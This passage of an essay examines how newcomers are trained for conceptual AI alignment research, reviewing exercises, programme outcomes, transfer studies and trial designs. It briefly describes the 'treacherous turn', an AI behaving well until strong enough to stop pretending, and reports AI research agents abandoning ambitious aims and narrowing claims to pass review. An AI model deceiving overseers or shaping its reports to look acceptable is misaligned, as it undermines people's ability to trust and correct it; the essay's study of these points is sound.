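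But when a problem is solved, somebody has already put it into a form that has an answer. Another of Ngo's exercises is about two men who each have three gloves, any two of which sell for $5 as a pair. Each man can sell one pair alone, but together they can sell three pairs for $15, so the core contains every split that gives each man at least $5. Finding the core finishes the exercise, but the men still have to agree on how to divide the remaining $5. Ngo suggests the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds over every order in which people could join. Each man adds $5 if he joins first and $10 if he joins second, so each gets $7.50, but no calculation can show whether this is what people mean by a fair split.

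Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, give a similar example of a conceptual question: whether a formal definition faithfully represents an intuitive idea. They call a question conceptual if people have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, but can still make progress by considering arguments.

Cooper and colleagues' tests of language models offer weak support for people who doubt that solved problems prepare learners for conceptual questions. The researchers rated 951 critiques of arguments about subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics, then asked models to rate the same critiques. Giving models extra time to "think" before answering changed Claude Opus 4.1's error score from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, which are small differences given the margin of error. The researchers'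 best guess is that companies train models to think mainly on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. Students, however, may learn something from a proof that a model does not.

The methods differ a great deal in what can tell learners that they are wrong.

| Method | Source of feedback | What the feedback leaves open |
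|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant's fixed point exercises | A proof, sometimes checked by other solvers | Whether the theorem is useful in research |
| Iliad Intensive | Published solutions and lecturers | Whether a solution's assumptions are right |
| Runtime estimates | Program output | Anything a program cannot measure |
| Prototypical examples drill | A partner | Whether a concrete example is also correct |
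| Conjecture workshop | A facilitator's questions | Whether the conjecture is true |
| Fast experiment design | A mentor | Whether another mentor would agree |
| Ngo's list | Linked answers to some questions | Whether a different answer is also right |
| Builder-breaker | A critic's counterexample | Whether a proposal that survives is safe |
| Reading groups | A facilitator and the other members | Whether the concepts they share are sound |
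| Karnofsky's writing cycle | The writer, then outside critics | Mistakes that all of them miss |
| AFFINE | Learners who ask for explanations, and mentors | Whether a new idea is worth years of work |

Very little of this feedback addresses whether the learner chose a good question. Participants who build a game tree can at least count how many strategies run into the same obstacle, although they chose the strategies themselves. Otherwise, learners depend on other people's opinions, which vary even in larger fields. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes two trials at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

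A fair test would therefore need several judges. Equally prepared newcomers could spend a month on either Garrabrant's problems or Hebbar's, then all write about the same vague, unfamiliar question. The judges would read the results without knowing which problems each writer had worked on. Fewer false claims from Garrabrant's group would favour solved problems, while open problems would be favoured if Hebbar's group more often made the question precise.

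### Concepts that are hard to unlearn

One reader of Ngo's list thought that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) might have done more harm than good, because it introduced many distinctions that the reader later found "hard to think around". One example was Bostrom's division of superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence thinks like a human but much faster, a collective one consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality one is much cleverer. The reader also mentioned the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

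These ideas can cause trouble even if they are true. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one language model, each working faster than a person and all reading the same notes. Someone who has learned Bostrom's distinction between speed and collective superintelligence may ask which one this is, though it has features of both and the answer might not matter. Someone who hasn't learned the distinction might ask instead whether copies with the same blind spots can correct one another's mistakes.

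Another reader had the same worry and wanted to protect "fragile baby ontologies", meaning new ways of dividing up the world, from a field where people take words such as "objective" and "reward" for granted. But working on such ideas alone was slow and "feedback-impoverished", and made it harder to keep up with current developments. The lack of feedback is a serious drawback. People can easily correct a learner's mistake about inner misalignment because they know the term, but if the learner has invented a replacement, they have to understand it first, and few will make that effort for a beginner.

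Learning the standard concepts can also be the quickest way to find their limits. Some readers objected that the Iliad Intensive's argument about utility functions overlooked incomplete preferences. They knew the argument well enough to notice this gap, which a newcomer who had avoided the concept of utility would have missed.

The worried reader suggested treating a frame as a role in a play, with clear moments for entering and leaving it. But they doubted this would be enough, because people absorb assumptions without noticing and find it extremely hard to stop seeing things that way.

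Exercises can reduce the problem by asking for alternatives, and the critic of *Superintelligence* particularly liked the ones on Ngo's list that do this. In one, Ngo describes a test for whether a neural network plans ahead: give it more time before it acts and see if it does better. The learner must think of a different test. One answer is to block a network's usual route through a maze and see whether it takes the best detour on the first attempt. A network could pass one test and fail the other, which would give the learner a reason to ask whether "planning" is a single thing.

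A third reader wanted more small worked examples, such as a simple program that several descriptions fit about equally well. For instance, a cleaning robot might be programmed to pick up any dirt beneath it, otherwise move towards the nearest dirt, and stop if there is none. It could be described as wanting a clean room or as wanting to collect dirt, and both descriptions predict everything it does. They would lead to different predictions if the robot could also empty its bin onto the floor, since a robot that wanted to collect dirt would do so and start again. The program doesn't determine which description is right. Such an exercise teaches learners to use the word "goal" and shows them when it stops being useful.

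A teacher could test whether learning a concept makes people less able to question it by giving the cleaning robot exercise to learners who have studied goals in AI systems and to learners who have not. Studying the concept has hindered the first group if they more often insist that one of the two descriptions must be right, and helped them if they more quickly see that the program doesn't determine which is right.

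### Whether to require written work

The best argument for required writing is that people are poor judges of how well they understand their own ideas. Karnofsky often finds when he starts writing that he doesn't know what he thinks. Hebbar asks for pseudocode because a sentence such as "simulate every possible AI" hides how much is missing. Someone who only talks about an idea could believe in it for a month because sympathetic listeners fill in the gaps.

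AFFINE's organisers object that people who have to finish something will choose a question they can finish. Such people may also respond to criticism by making smaller claims, like the newcomer who excludes stones from her paper instead of looking for a better definition of a goal.

Kirgis and colleagues observed AI agents doing much the same thing. They gave each agent a research question from an unpublished paper, six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing credits, and asked for a paper good enough for a leading conference. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. AI reviewers rejected almost every draft, often for good reasons. Writing had exposed the faults, but instead of reconsidering their approach, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until they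 could call the papers honest.

This is only an analogy to people, and it doesn't show that deadlines were to blame. Both agents finished with more than half of their credits unspent and hours left. If learners also settle for easier questions because they misjudge how much more they could do, removing the deadline won't help much.

The two sides are also closer than they appear, and disagree mainly about when other people should judge the work. Karnofsky shows nobody his early drafts, and AFFINE's participants covered whiteboards with writing. A programme could require a page of writing every week and promise never to grade or publish it, though AFFINE's experience suggests participants might not believe the promise. It could also ask for a record of failed attempts, so someone who stayed with a hard question would still have something to hand in.

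Such a programme could compare participants who have to hand in a weekly page with participants who don't. Each person would state their question and main claim at the start and end. If the writers' questions had become narrower and easier while the others' had not, that would be good evidence for the view of AFFINE's organisers. If the others found serious flaws in their claims as soon as they tried to write them down, that would be good evidence for the view of those who advocate writing.

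### What to teach as AI improves

In *AFFINE a retrospective*, the organisers predict that AI will keep improving faster at research within an accepted frame than at other research, because good work within a frame is easier to recognise and reward. They don't expect AI systems to handle the philosophical subtleties of a pre-paradigmatic field properly. They therefore think that finding the right questions and stating them clearly will be "decisive for research in the future" and is the most useful thing to teach now.

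The evidence from 2026 strongly supports the part about well-specified problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI says that scores on its existing mathematics benchmarks could hardly rise any further, and that it then expanded its tests on other problems.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and, according to Free Press Journal, came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a wrong sign in a proof and reports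 that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts.

About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would make its success rate easier to judge.

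In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a *Financial Times* article, says that researchers have verified the proof, but this is second-hand.

### Checking what a proof is about

Even a computer-checked proof may not prove what people think it does. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a version in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version didn't match the proof in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

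The same kind of mismatch could easily occur in agent foundations. When the robot is certain it will not choose the ten-dollar bill, the usual formula for valuing that choice gives 0/0. Lean's mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so every outcome of taking the ten would have probability 0, the ten would be worth 0, and the robot would do better to take the five. Lean would accept a proof of this, although the result comes from a convention about division and doesn't show how an agent should choose.

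Someone who had worked through Demski and Garrabrant's example might notice this at once. That is a reason to keep teaching the mathematics even if AI can do the exercises, and AFFINE's organisers themselves write that it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work one could not do oneself. But it is also a reason to change the exercises. For example, a teacher could hand out several correct formal proofs, only one of which proves the intended claim, and ask learners to identify that one.

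A correct proof can also leave people without an explanation. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that one of OpenAI's October results had removed some technical difficulties from his work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. This would be worse for agent foundations researchers than for Kim, because the purpose of deconfusion is for people to understand something.

### Whether AI can find the questions

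The evidence about less well-specified research is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. They also asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea for one of the failures. The researchers' ideas covered seven failures, and the agents' best method did better than the best human idea on all seven. The agents overtook the human ideas after about six hours on average.

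Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was unequal. The agents could test a method and try again, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas the researchers could not revise their ideas. More importantly for AFFINE's claim, people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks that measured them. If nobody had yet worked out how to measure a failure, the agents would have had no score to improve.

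However, the study offers little evidence that people are better at choosing a direction once the goal is clear. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Left alone, agents tended to settle on one familiar approach, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy were of one general kind. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the novelty score of the winning sycophancy method rose from 39 to 64. The human ideas scored 36.

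The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had a less well-defined task and did much worse. They did all the programming and ran hundreds of experiments, but the original researchers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses similar to the researchers' but abandoned them after small, weak tests, and one agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. This suggests that current agents lack judgement about whether they have answered a question. The study doesn't show whether they can find a good question, because the researchers supplied both questions.

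OpenAI's manuscripts might provide better evidence on this point. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI can already find new questions in mathematics. But alignment researchers lack the long-standing agreement that mathematicians have on what counts as a clear question.

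*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between "crisp" tasks, which experts can reliably check, and "fuzzy" ones. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident than AFFINE's organisers that people will be good at the fuzzy tasks. Physicists, for example, widely believed that a substance called the aether carried light, until experiments and a new theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues also imagine a later stage in which AI agents propose new research paradigms and people judge them, much as a funding body judges the projects it pays for. Teachers would then need to spend more time on how to judge paradigms and less on how to invent them.

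One could test AFFINE's prediction by giving AI agents and newcomers the same broad subject, asking them to come up with their own questions about it, and having experienced researchers rate the questions without knowing who wrote them. If the agents kept improving at proofs but not at finding questions, AFFINE's organisers would be right about what to teach. If the agents' questions were as good as the newcomers', people would have less reason to specialise in finding questions.

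### AI as a critic

AI might also change how people learn by giving feedback to learners who have no mentor. Cooper and colleagues' models had to do part of a critic's job, which is to tell a good objection from a bad one. One of their examples is this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

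The argument about Aunt Dahlia and Bertie seems to derive a moral conclusion from two factual premises. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave this critique 0.9 out of 1, but the human raters gave it almost no credit, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and one can accept it without thinking that Bertie ought to do anything. A better critique, which the raters scored between 0.95 and 1, is that the second premise is the moral one, since it commits us to everything Aunt Dahlia believes about what people ought to do.

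Newer and larger models generally did better. GPT-5 did best, with an error score of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. The error score is the average penalty for ranking two critiques in the wrong order, with larger penalties when the human ratings were further apart. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. But one person provided most of the ratings, and a model could have improved its score by recognising the style of the stronger critiques.

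The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the faults as about equally important. A beginner might do the same. One reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. The study also can't show how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

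None of these studies gave AI criticism to learners. A teacher could test its effect by starting with a draft that has one hidden flaw, such as the early version of the warehouse argument that takes an AI's goal for granted. Some learners would discuss the draft with an AI critic and others with a human partner. A week later, both groups would get a new draft with the same kind of flaw and no help. If the AI critic had merely found the flaw for its learners, they would probably do worse than the other group on the second draft.

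## Evidence that practice carries over to original research

After a month of proposing and breaking plans to guard a diamond, a learner might have enjoyed the work, feel more skilled at finding flaws, find more flaws in an unfamiliar plan than an untrained person would, or go on to do better original research. These outcomes are different grades of evidence for the exercise. A questionnaire is enough to measure enjoyment and self-reported learning. Measuring improvement on similar tasks, which psychologists call near transfer, requires a test and someone to compare the learner with. Better original research, a case of far transfer, may take years to appear, and judges may disagree about what is original.

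People can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Thomas Kwa worked with Nate Soares on a MIRI project that tried to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he says he "definitely learned to think more concretely about cognition", the main skill Soares was trying to teach, but was "pretty underwhelmed" with what the project produced. The group usually examined a problem, decided it was intractable or not what they wanted, and dropped it after a few days to months. Wentworth doesn't know whether his workshops have lasting effects, and few organisers have looked for effects on research.

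### What the programmes measured

Adam Shimi's Refine had the most demanding definition of success. Shimi wanted the incubator, which the AI company Conjecture hosted from August to October 2022, to produce conceptual researchers with their own radically different agendas. A few weeks after it ended, he reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that none of the five participants had met this target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. A third was still working out an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt unready to work on alignment directly.

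Although Refine completely failed to meet Shimi's target, all five participants said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the alignment problem deeply, though others were critical, and some participants had already been working in the field.

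Five people are too few to show that the method doesn't work. Even if Refine had given each participant a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, an extraordinary rate, the chance of no successes would still be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A few weeks is also very little time to develop such an agenda.

Shimi blamed the result partly on recruitment. He had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist sites, so he could not expect to get a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he had spent too much time on his own ideas and on giving feedback. He would now begin with explicit exercises, a broad tour of the field, and an early effort to find as many flaws as possible in models of alignment. That effort sounds a lot like builder-breaker, but Shimi had no plans for another cohort, so he did not test whether it would have helped.

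AI Safety Camp puts participants in small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024) followed 101 people from three online camps. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting work from the camp itself. After setting aside people with earlier research experience in related fields, the assessors found eight who had plausibly changed career. In a survey they ran, 4 of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal. If none of the non-respondents would have said so, the true figure is 4 of 249, or 1.6%.

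The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and two of Arb Research's directors had attended the camp, though the lead assessor worked independently. He did not measure the quality of anyone's research. The camp covers many kinds of work, so even the eight career changes may have little to do with conceptual research.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which cover both of the groups Wentworth trained in 2022. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied, and 68% of them had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 31%, if nobody else had published, to about 85%, if everybody else had. Asked about their publications, 78% said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but only 8% said MATS had made its quality much higher. The published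 results do not separate theorists from people who ran experiments.

| Programme | People measured | Time since taking part | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | 5 | A few weeks | A radically different research agenda | None |
| AI Safety Camp, three online camps | 101 | Varied by camp | A first publication on AI or AI safety | 21% |
| MATS, first four programmes | 72 | About six months to two years | Any published alignment research | 68% |
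| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 36 | About five months | A paper, post or code | 75% |

None of these programmes compared its participants with similar people who had not taken part. The programmes' percentages also can't be compared, because the definitions of success differ so much and because alumni publish more as time passes. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis from 2026, reports that 26 of 42 people from one cohort had published something about two years later, compared with 12 of 87 from a cohort that had finished only about six months before. This difference is very weak evidence about which cohort learned more.

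MIRI's summer fellows programme taught material closer to agent foundations, but MIRI reported hiring as the outcome. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) planned to run the first programme in July 2015, with three weeks of training in technical research on aligning superintelligence, if it could find at least 14 good participants. By 2019 the programme lasted about two weeks and included several days of work with MIRI staff on open questions, according to CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*.

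MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) credits a fundraiser and that summer's workshops for the decision to hire Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant. MIRI had only three research fellows when the fundraiser began, according to its *Final fundraiser day* (2015). Garrabrant went on to write the fixed point exercises and co-write *Embedded Agency*. But the workshops may have attracted people who were already good researchers rather than trained them, since Bárász had already co-written the work on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other.

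### Were the successful alumni already able?

Selection could explain all of these results, even if nobody learned anything. A programme might receive 1,000 applications, 50 of them from people who would go on to do original research without any help. If it admits 30 of these people and 20 others, and teaches them nothing, 60% of its alumni will still do original research, compared with about 2% of the applicants it rejected.

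Programmes are often very selective, which makes it hard to tell whether their exercises improve later research. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS (2026) and about 120 received offers. Hebbar used his diamond problem to choose people, so if those who answered well later do good research, this may only show that he chose well.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) is an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety. None of the programmes had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had defined its measures of success before a cohort began. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024 would have taken part without a stipend. People with that much motivation are the most likely to have entered alignment research without a programme.

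According to MATS, about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Chris Clay found a similar share in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. He asked for help studying how many would have entered the field anyway, but as far as Thomas-Walters could tell, nobody had taken this up.

However, selection does not rule out a training effect. The imaginary programme would have the same 60% success rate if the organisers had admitted only 15 of the able people and taught another 15 to do original research, so the alumni figures cannot distinguish the two cases. People can also become more skilled after they apply. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* reports that its author was told at a workshop in 2015 that they were probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI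 safety, but later worked on more than five papers they were proud of in a single year. The author also knows many people who went from little mathematics or computer science to novel research within a few years. These people mostly taught themselves, though, so their progress is better evidence that people can learn to do research than that they need a programme.

Getting a job in the field is weak evidence of better research, because a stronger résumé, professional contacts or a reference can get someone hired without making them better at research. In a 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni credited the programme with increasing their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with giving them professional contacts, and 21 with getting them a reference from a mentor.

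Admissions decisions are also imprecise, which gives organisers a way to separate the effects of selection from those of training. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. Everyone in these cohorts had already passed the same selection, which makes the applications look less informative than they were. If scores are this noisy, applicants who barely got in are probably much like those who narrowly missed. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing these two groups eighteen months later. Organisers already have the scores and could find most people's jobs online, though they would need a proper basis for using the data.

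An organiser of another programme, ML4Good, objected that ML4Good runs mainly for its three best participants, and that this comparison would never include anyone like them. MATS has also considered it plausible that one to five people per cohort account for most of its impact. Thomas-Walters replied to the organiser that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may do most of its good near the cutoff. She suggests counting people who work full-time on AI safety, with publications as a secondary measure, but neither measure shows whether someone has had an original idea in conceptual research. To judge that, experts would have to read the work without knowing who had been admitted.

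### Noticing that an idea applies

Psychologists have run controlled experiments on some of the skills these exercises are meant to teach. The most relevant to Wentworth's *Framing Practicum* are Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak's studies of how people solve a new problem by analogy with an old one.

*Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) describes experiments in which students tried to solve a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that rays can destroy, but rays strong enough to do so will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. One solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that only the tumour receives a strong dose. About 10% of people think of this without help.

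Some students first read a story about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. The roads to it were mined so that a small group could pass but a large force would set off the mines, so the general split his army into small groups that arrived by different roads at the same time. About 30% of these students solved the medical puzzle, rising to about 75% when the experimenters told them that the story might help. Most of the students could use the idea, but fewer than half of them thought of it without the hint, even though they had read the story minutes earlier.

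This strongly supports Wentworth's claim that noticing where a concept applies is the hard part. It is less encouraging about his exercise, because participants already know which concept to use, just as the students who received the hint did.

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak gave people two stories with the same underlying idea and asked how the stories were alike. About 45% then solved the medical puzzle before any hint, compared with about 20% of people who had compared one such story with an unrelated one. People who described the shared idea well were the most likely to solve the puzzle. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 57 experiments on comparing cases and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation over other ways of teaching, which puts the average learner who compared cases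 ahead of about 69% of those taught in other ways.

These results favour asking for three examples instead of one, but only if participants then compare them. Someone who lists burning houses, a heavy rock and a car should also say what brings each one back to normal, and would then notice that the rock doesn't quite fit. Some weeks later, a teacher could present a mixture of situations, some with no stable equilibrium, and ask what is going on in each without naming any concept. Participants would be practising what researchers have to do. Gick and Holyoak's participants read stories that someone else had written, so it is unclear whether finding one's own examples works better or worse.

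### Teaching people to solve unfamiliar problems

Alan Schoenfeld had more success with broader skills. His *Learning to Think Mathematically* (1992) describes more than a hundred videotapes of students working on unfamiliar math problems. In about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stuck with it until they ran out of time, however badly it was going. They often knew enough mathematics to solve the problem but never stopped to reconsider. A mathematician who remembered less of the relevant geometry did better by trying several ideas and dropping the ones that weren't working.

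Schoenfeld taught a course in which students worked on problems in small groups while he walked around the room. At any moment he could ask them what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. At first the students had no answers. By the end of the course they had started asking themselves these questions, and fewer than 20% of their attempts followed the old pattern.

He had compared an earlier, month-long version of the course with a course on computer programming. The 11 students who studied problem solving improved much more than the 8 who studied programming, including on some problems that did not closely resemble the ones he had taught. In a related study with Douglas Herrmann, students sorted 32 problems into groups. Before the course they tended to sort them by subject, and afterwards they sorted them more by method of solution, as mathematics professors did. This is close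 to the change that Wentworth hopes to produce with framing exercises.

These studies were small, students were not randomly assigned to the courses, and the problems had known answers. They are still better evidence than any alignment programme has about its own teaching, because Schoenfeld tested both groups before and after. They support Garrabrant's exercises as practice in problem solving, especially when a teacher is present to ask what a solver is trying to do. They give less support to working through the same problems alone, because nobody interrupts a solver who has been following a bad idea for an hour. The facilitator in Wentworth's conjecture workshop interrupts to ask what an idea means, but not whether it is worth pursuing.

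### What the reviews suggest

Reviews of far transfer are much more discouraging. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of earlier reviews of memory training, video games, music lessons and chess. People who trained their working memory got better at similar memory tasks. But effects on more distant abilities, such as reasoning, were small at most, and disappeared once the researchers accounted for placebo effects and journals' tendency to favor positive results.

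This is evidence against the hope that a drill will improve people's thinking in general. Practice at estimating how long a program takes to run will probably help people estimate the running time of other programs, but there is little reason to expect it to help them define an agent's goals. The review is less relevant to builder-breaker or Hebbar's problems, which use the same concepts and arguments as alignment research.

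Deliberate practice is focused work on specific weaknesses, usually with a teacher and quick feedback. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that it explains much of the difference between experts and everyone else. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies of how closely hours of practice predict performance. Practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions.

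Ericsson replied that many of these studies had counted activities that were not deliberate practice, and he obtained much larger figures after excluding them. The percentages also measure only how much practice explains differences between people. If every surgeon in a hospital had practised for 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, although none could operate without it. And because the studies were correlational, talented people may simply have practised more. The review does suggest that practice matters most where tasks are stable and results are clear, as in chess. Proofs and running-time estimates meet these conditions, but whiteboard discussions at AFFINE do not, despite AFFINE's high ratings.

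The research closest to the question of originality is on creativity training, in which people practise producing new ideas. In *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (2024), Ut Na Sio and Hugues Lortie-Forgues reviewed 169 studies from five decades. The average benefit was 0.53 standard deviations, but it fell to about 0.3 after they corrected for unpublished negative results. They also thought weaknesses in the studies had probably inflated the average. Researchers usually measure creativity with short tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick, and getting better at these may not make a person more likely to find a new definition of agency.

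### How large a trial would have to be

The most direct way to test whether training improves original research is to admit people at random. Suppose 10% of untrained people and 20% of trained people later produce research that independent judges consider original. Nobody knows the real rates, but a programme that doubled the rate would be doing very well.

Researchers usually want a trial to have at most a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expect. The second figure is the trial's power. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with training, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

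n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.2, this gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 people per group and 400 in total.

The Iliad Intensive's first cohort had 16 people. If the program had trained eight of them and turned eight away, the expected number of original researchers would have been between one and two in the trained group and about one in the other, a difference too small to count as evidence. It would take 25 such cohorts to reach 400 people. One edition of AI Safety Camp had 130 participants and a MATS cohort has about 120, but only some of them work on theory.

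The trial would have to be much larger if only 46% of people replied at the end, as in the MATS survey. The organisers would then need to start with about 435 people per group, though they could avoid most of this increase by searching for people's research instead of asking them about it. Shimi's target could also make the trial much larger, because it is much rarer than ordinary original research. If training raised the rate from 2% to 4%, the trial would need about 1,140 people per group.

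Organisers also have reasons not to admit people at random. Ryan Kidd, who replied to Thomas-Walters on behalf of MATS, wrote that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and only want to work with the best applicants. He also thinks that every cohort counts because artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Someone else suggested a lottery among applicants whom the organisers can't confidently rank, with the rules announced beforehand. This would be fairer than it sounds, because the existing ranking near the cutoff is already largely luck.

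Organisers who run a course repeatedly could also randomise when people start. Iliad planned courses for September and November 2026. It could have randomly assigned willing applicants to one or the other and tested everyone in October, after the first group had finished and before the second had begun. Nobody would have lost a place, but the comparison would have ended when the second group started, leaving no time for original research to appear.

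### Cheaper measures

A shorter trial therefore needs an outcome that can be measured within weeks. One possibility is blind grading of answers to a vague, unfamiliar question, which could also be used to compare Garrabrant's problems with Hebbar's. Both groups might get three hours to work out when two AI systems should count as one agent. The judges could give marks for proposing a precise definition, testing it on a difficult case, and admitting where it fails.

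Grades give more information per person than a record of who succeeded, so the trial can be smaller. If training raised grades by half a standard deviation, about 63 people per group would be enough. If everyone also took a similar test beforehand, and scores on the two tests correlated at 0.6, the number would fall to about 40, because the organisers could adjust for prior differences in ability. If the benefit were only 0.3 standard deviations, as in the corrected estimate for creativity training, they would need about 175 per group, or about 110 with the earlier test.

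Organisers would learn more from a test whose questions vary in how closely they resemble the training. After a course of builder-breaker on the diamond vault, they could ask learners to find the flaw in another plan for the vault, then in a plan for supervising an AI programmer, and finally in a definition of "agent". If scores rose only on the vault, the learners would have memorised a few counterexamples. Repeating the test three months later would show whether the improvement lasted.

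MATS has used a somewhat similar test for admissions, mostly with applicants who wanted to do experiments. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants who evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Mentors' teams ranked 47% of those with the top grade as candidates they might take, compared with 12% of those with the lowest. Test scores barely correlated with the main application score, so the test may have measured something the rest of the application missed.

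The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 64.4 average for those who received the top grade. A trial would have to supervise the test or allow everyone the same AI tools, since otherwise it might measure only who used a better model. Mentor ratings are not a good substitute for blind grading either. MATS asks mentors to rate four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but the ratings mostly rise and fall together, as if mentors were giving a single overall impression.

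The analysis of the MATS test checked scores against mentors' choices of whom to admit, not against the research that people later produced. Organisers of a trial could fill this gap by keeping the graded answers and, after two or three years, asking new judges to rate the participants' research. If high scorers had not done more original work by then, a programme that raised scores would have taught people to do well on the test.
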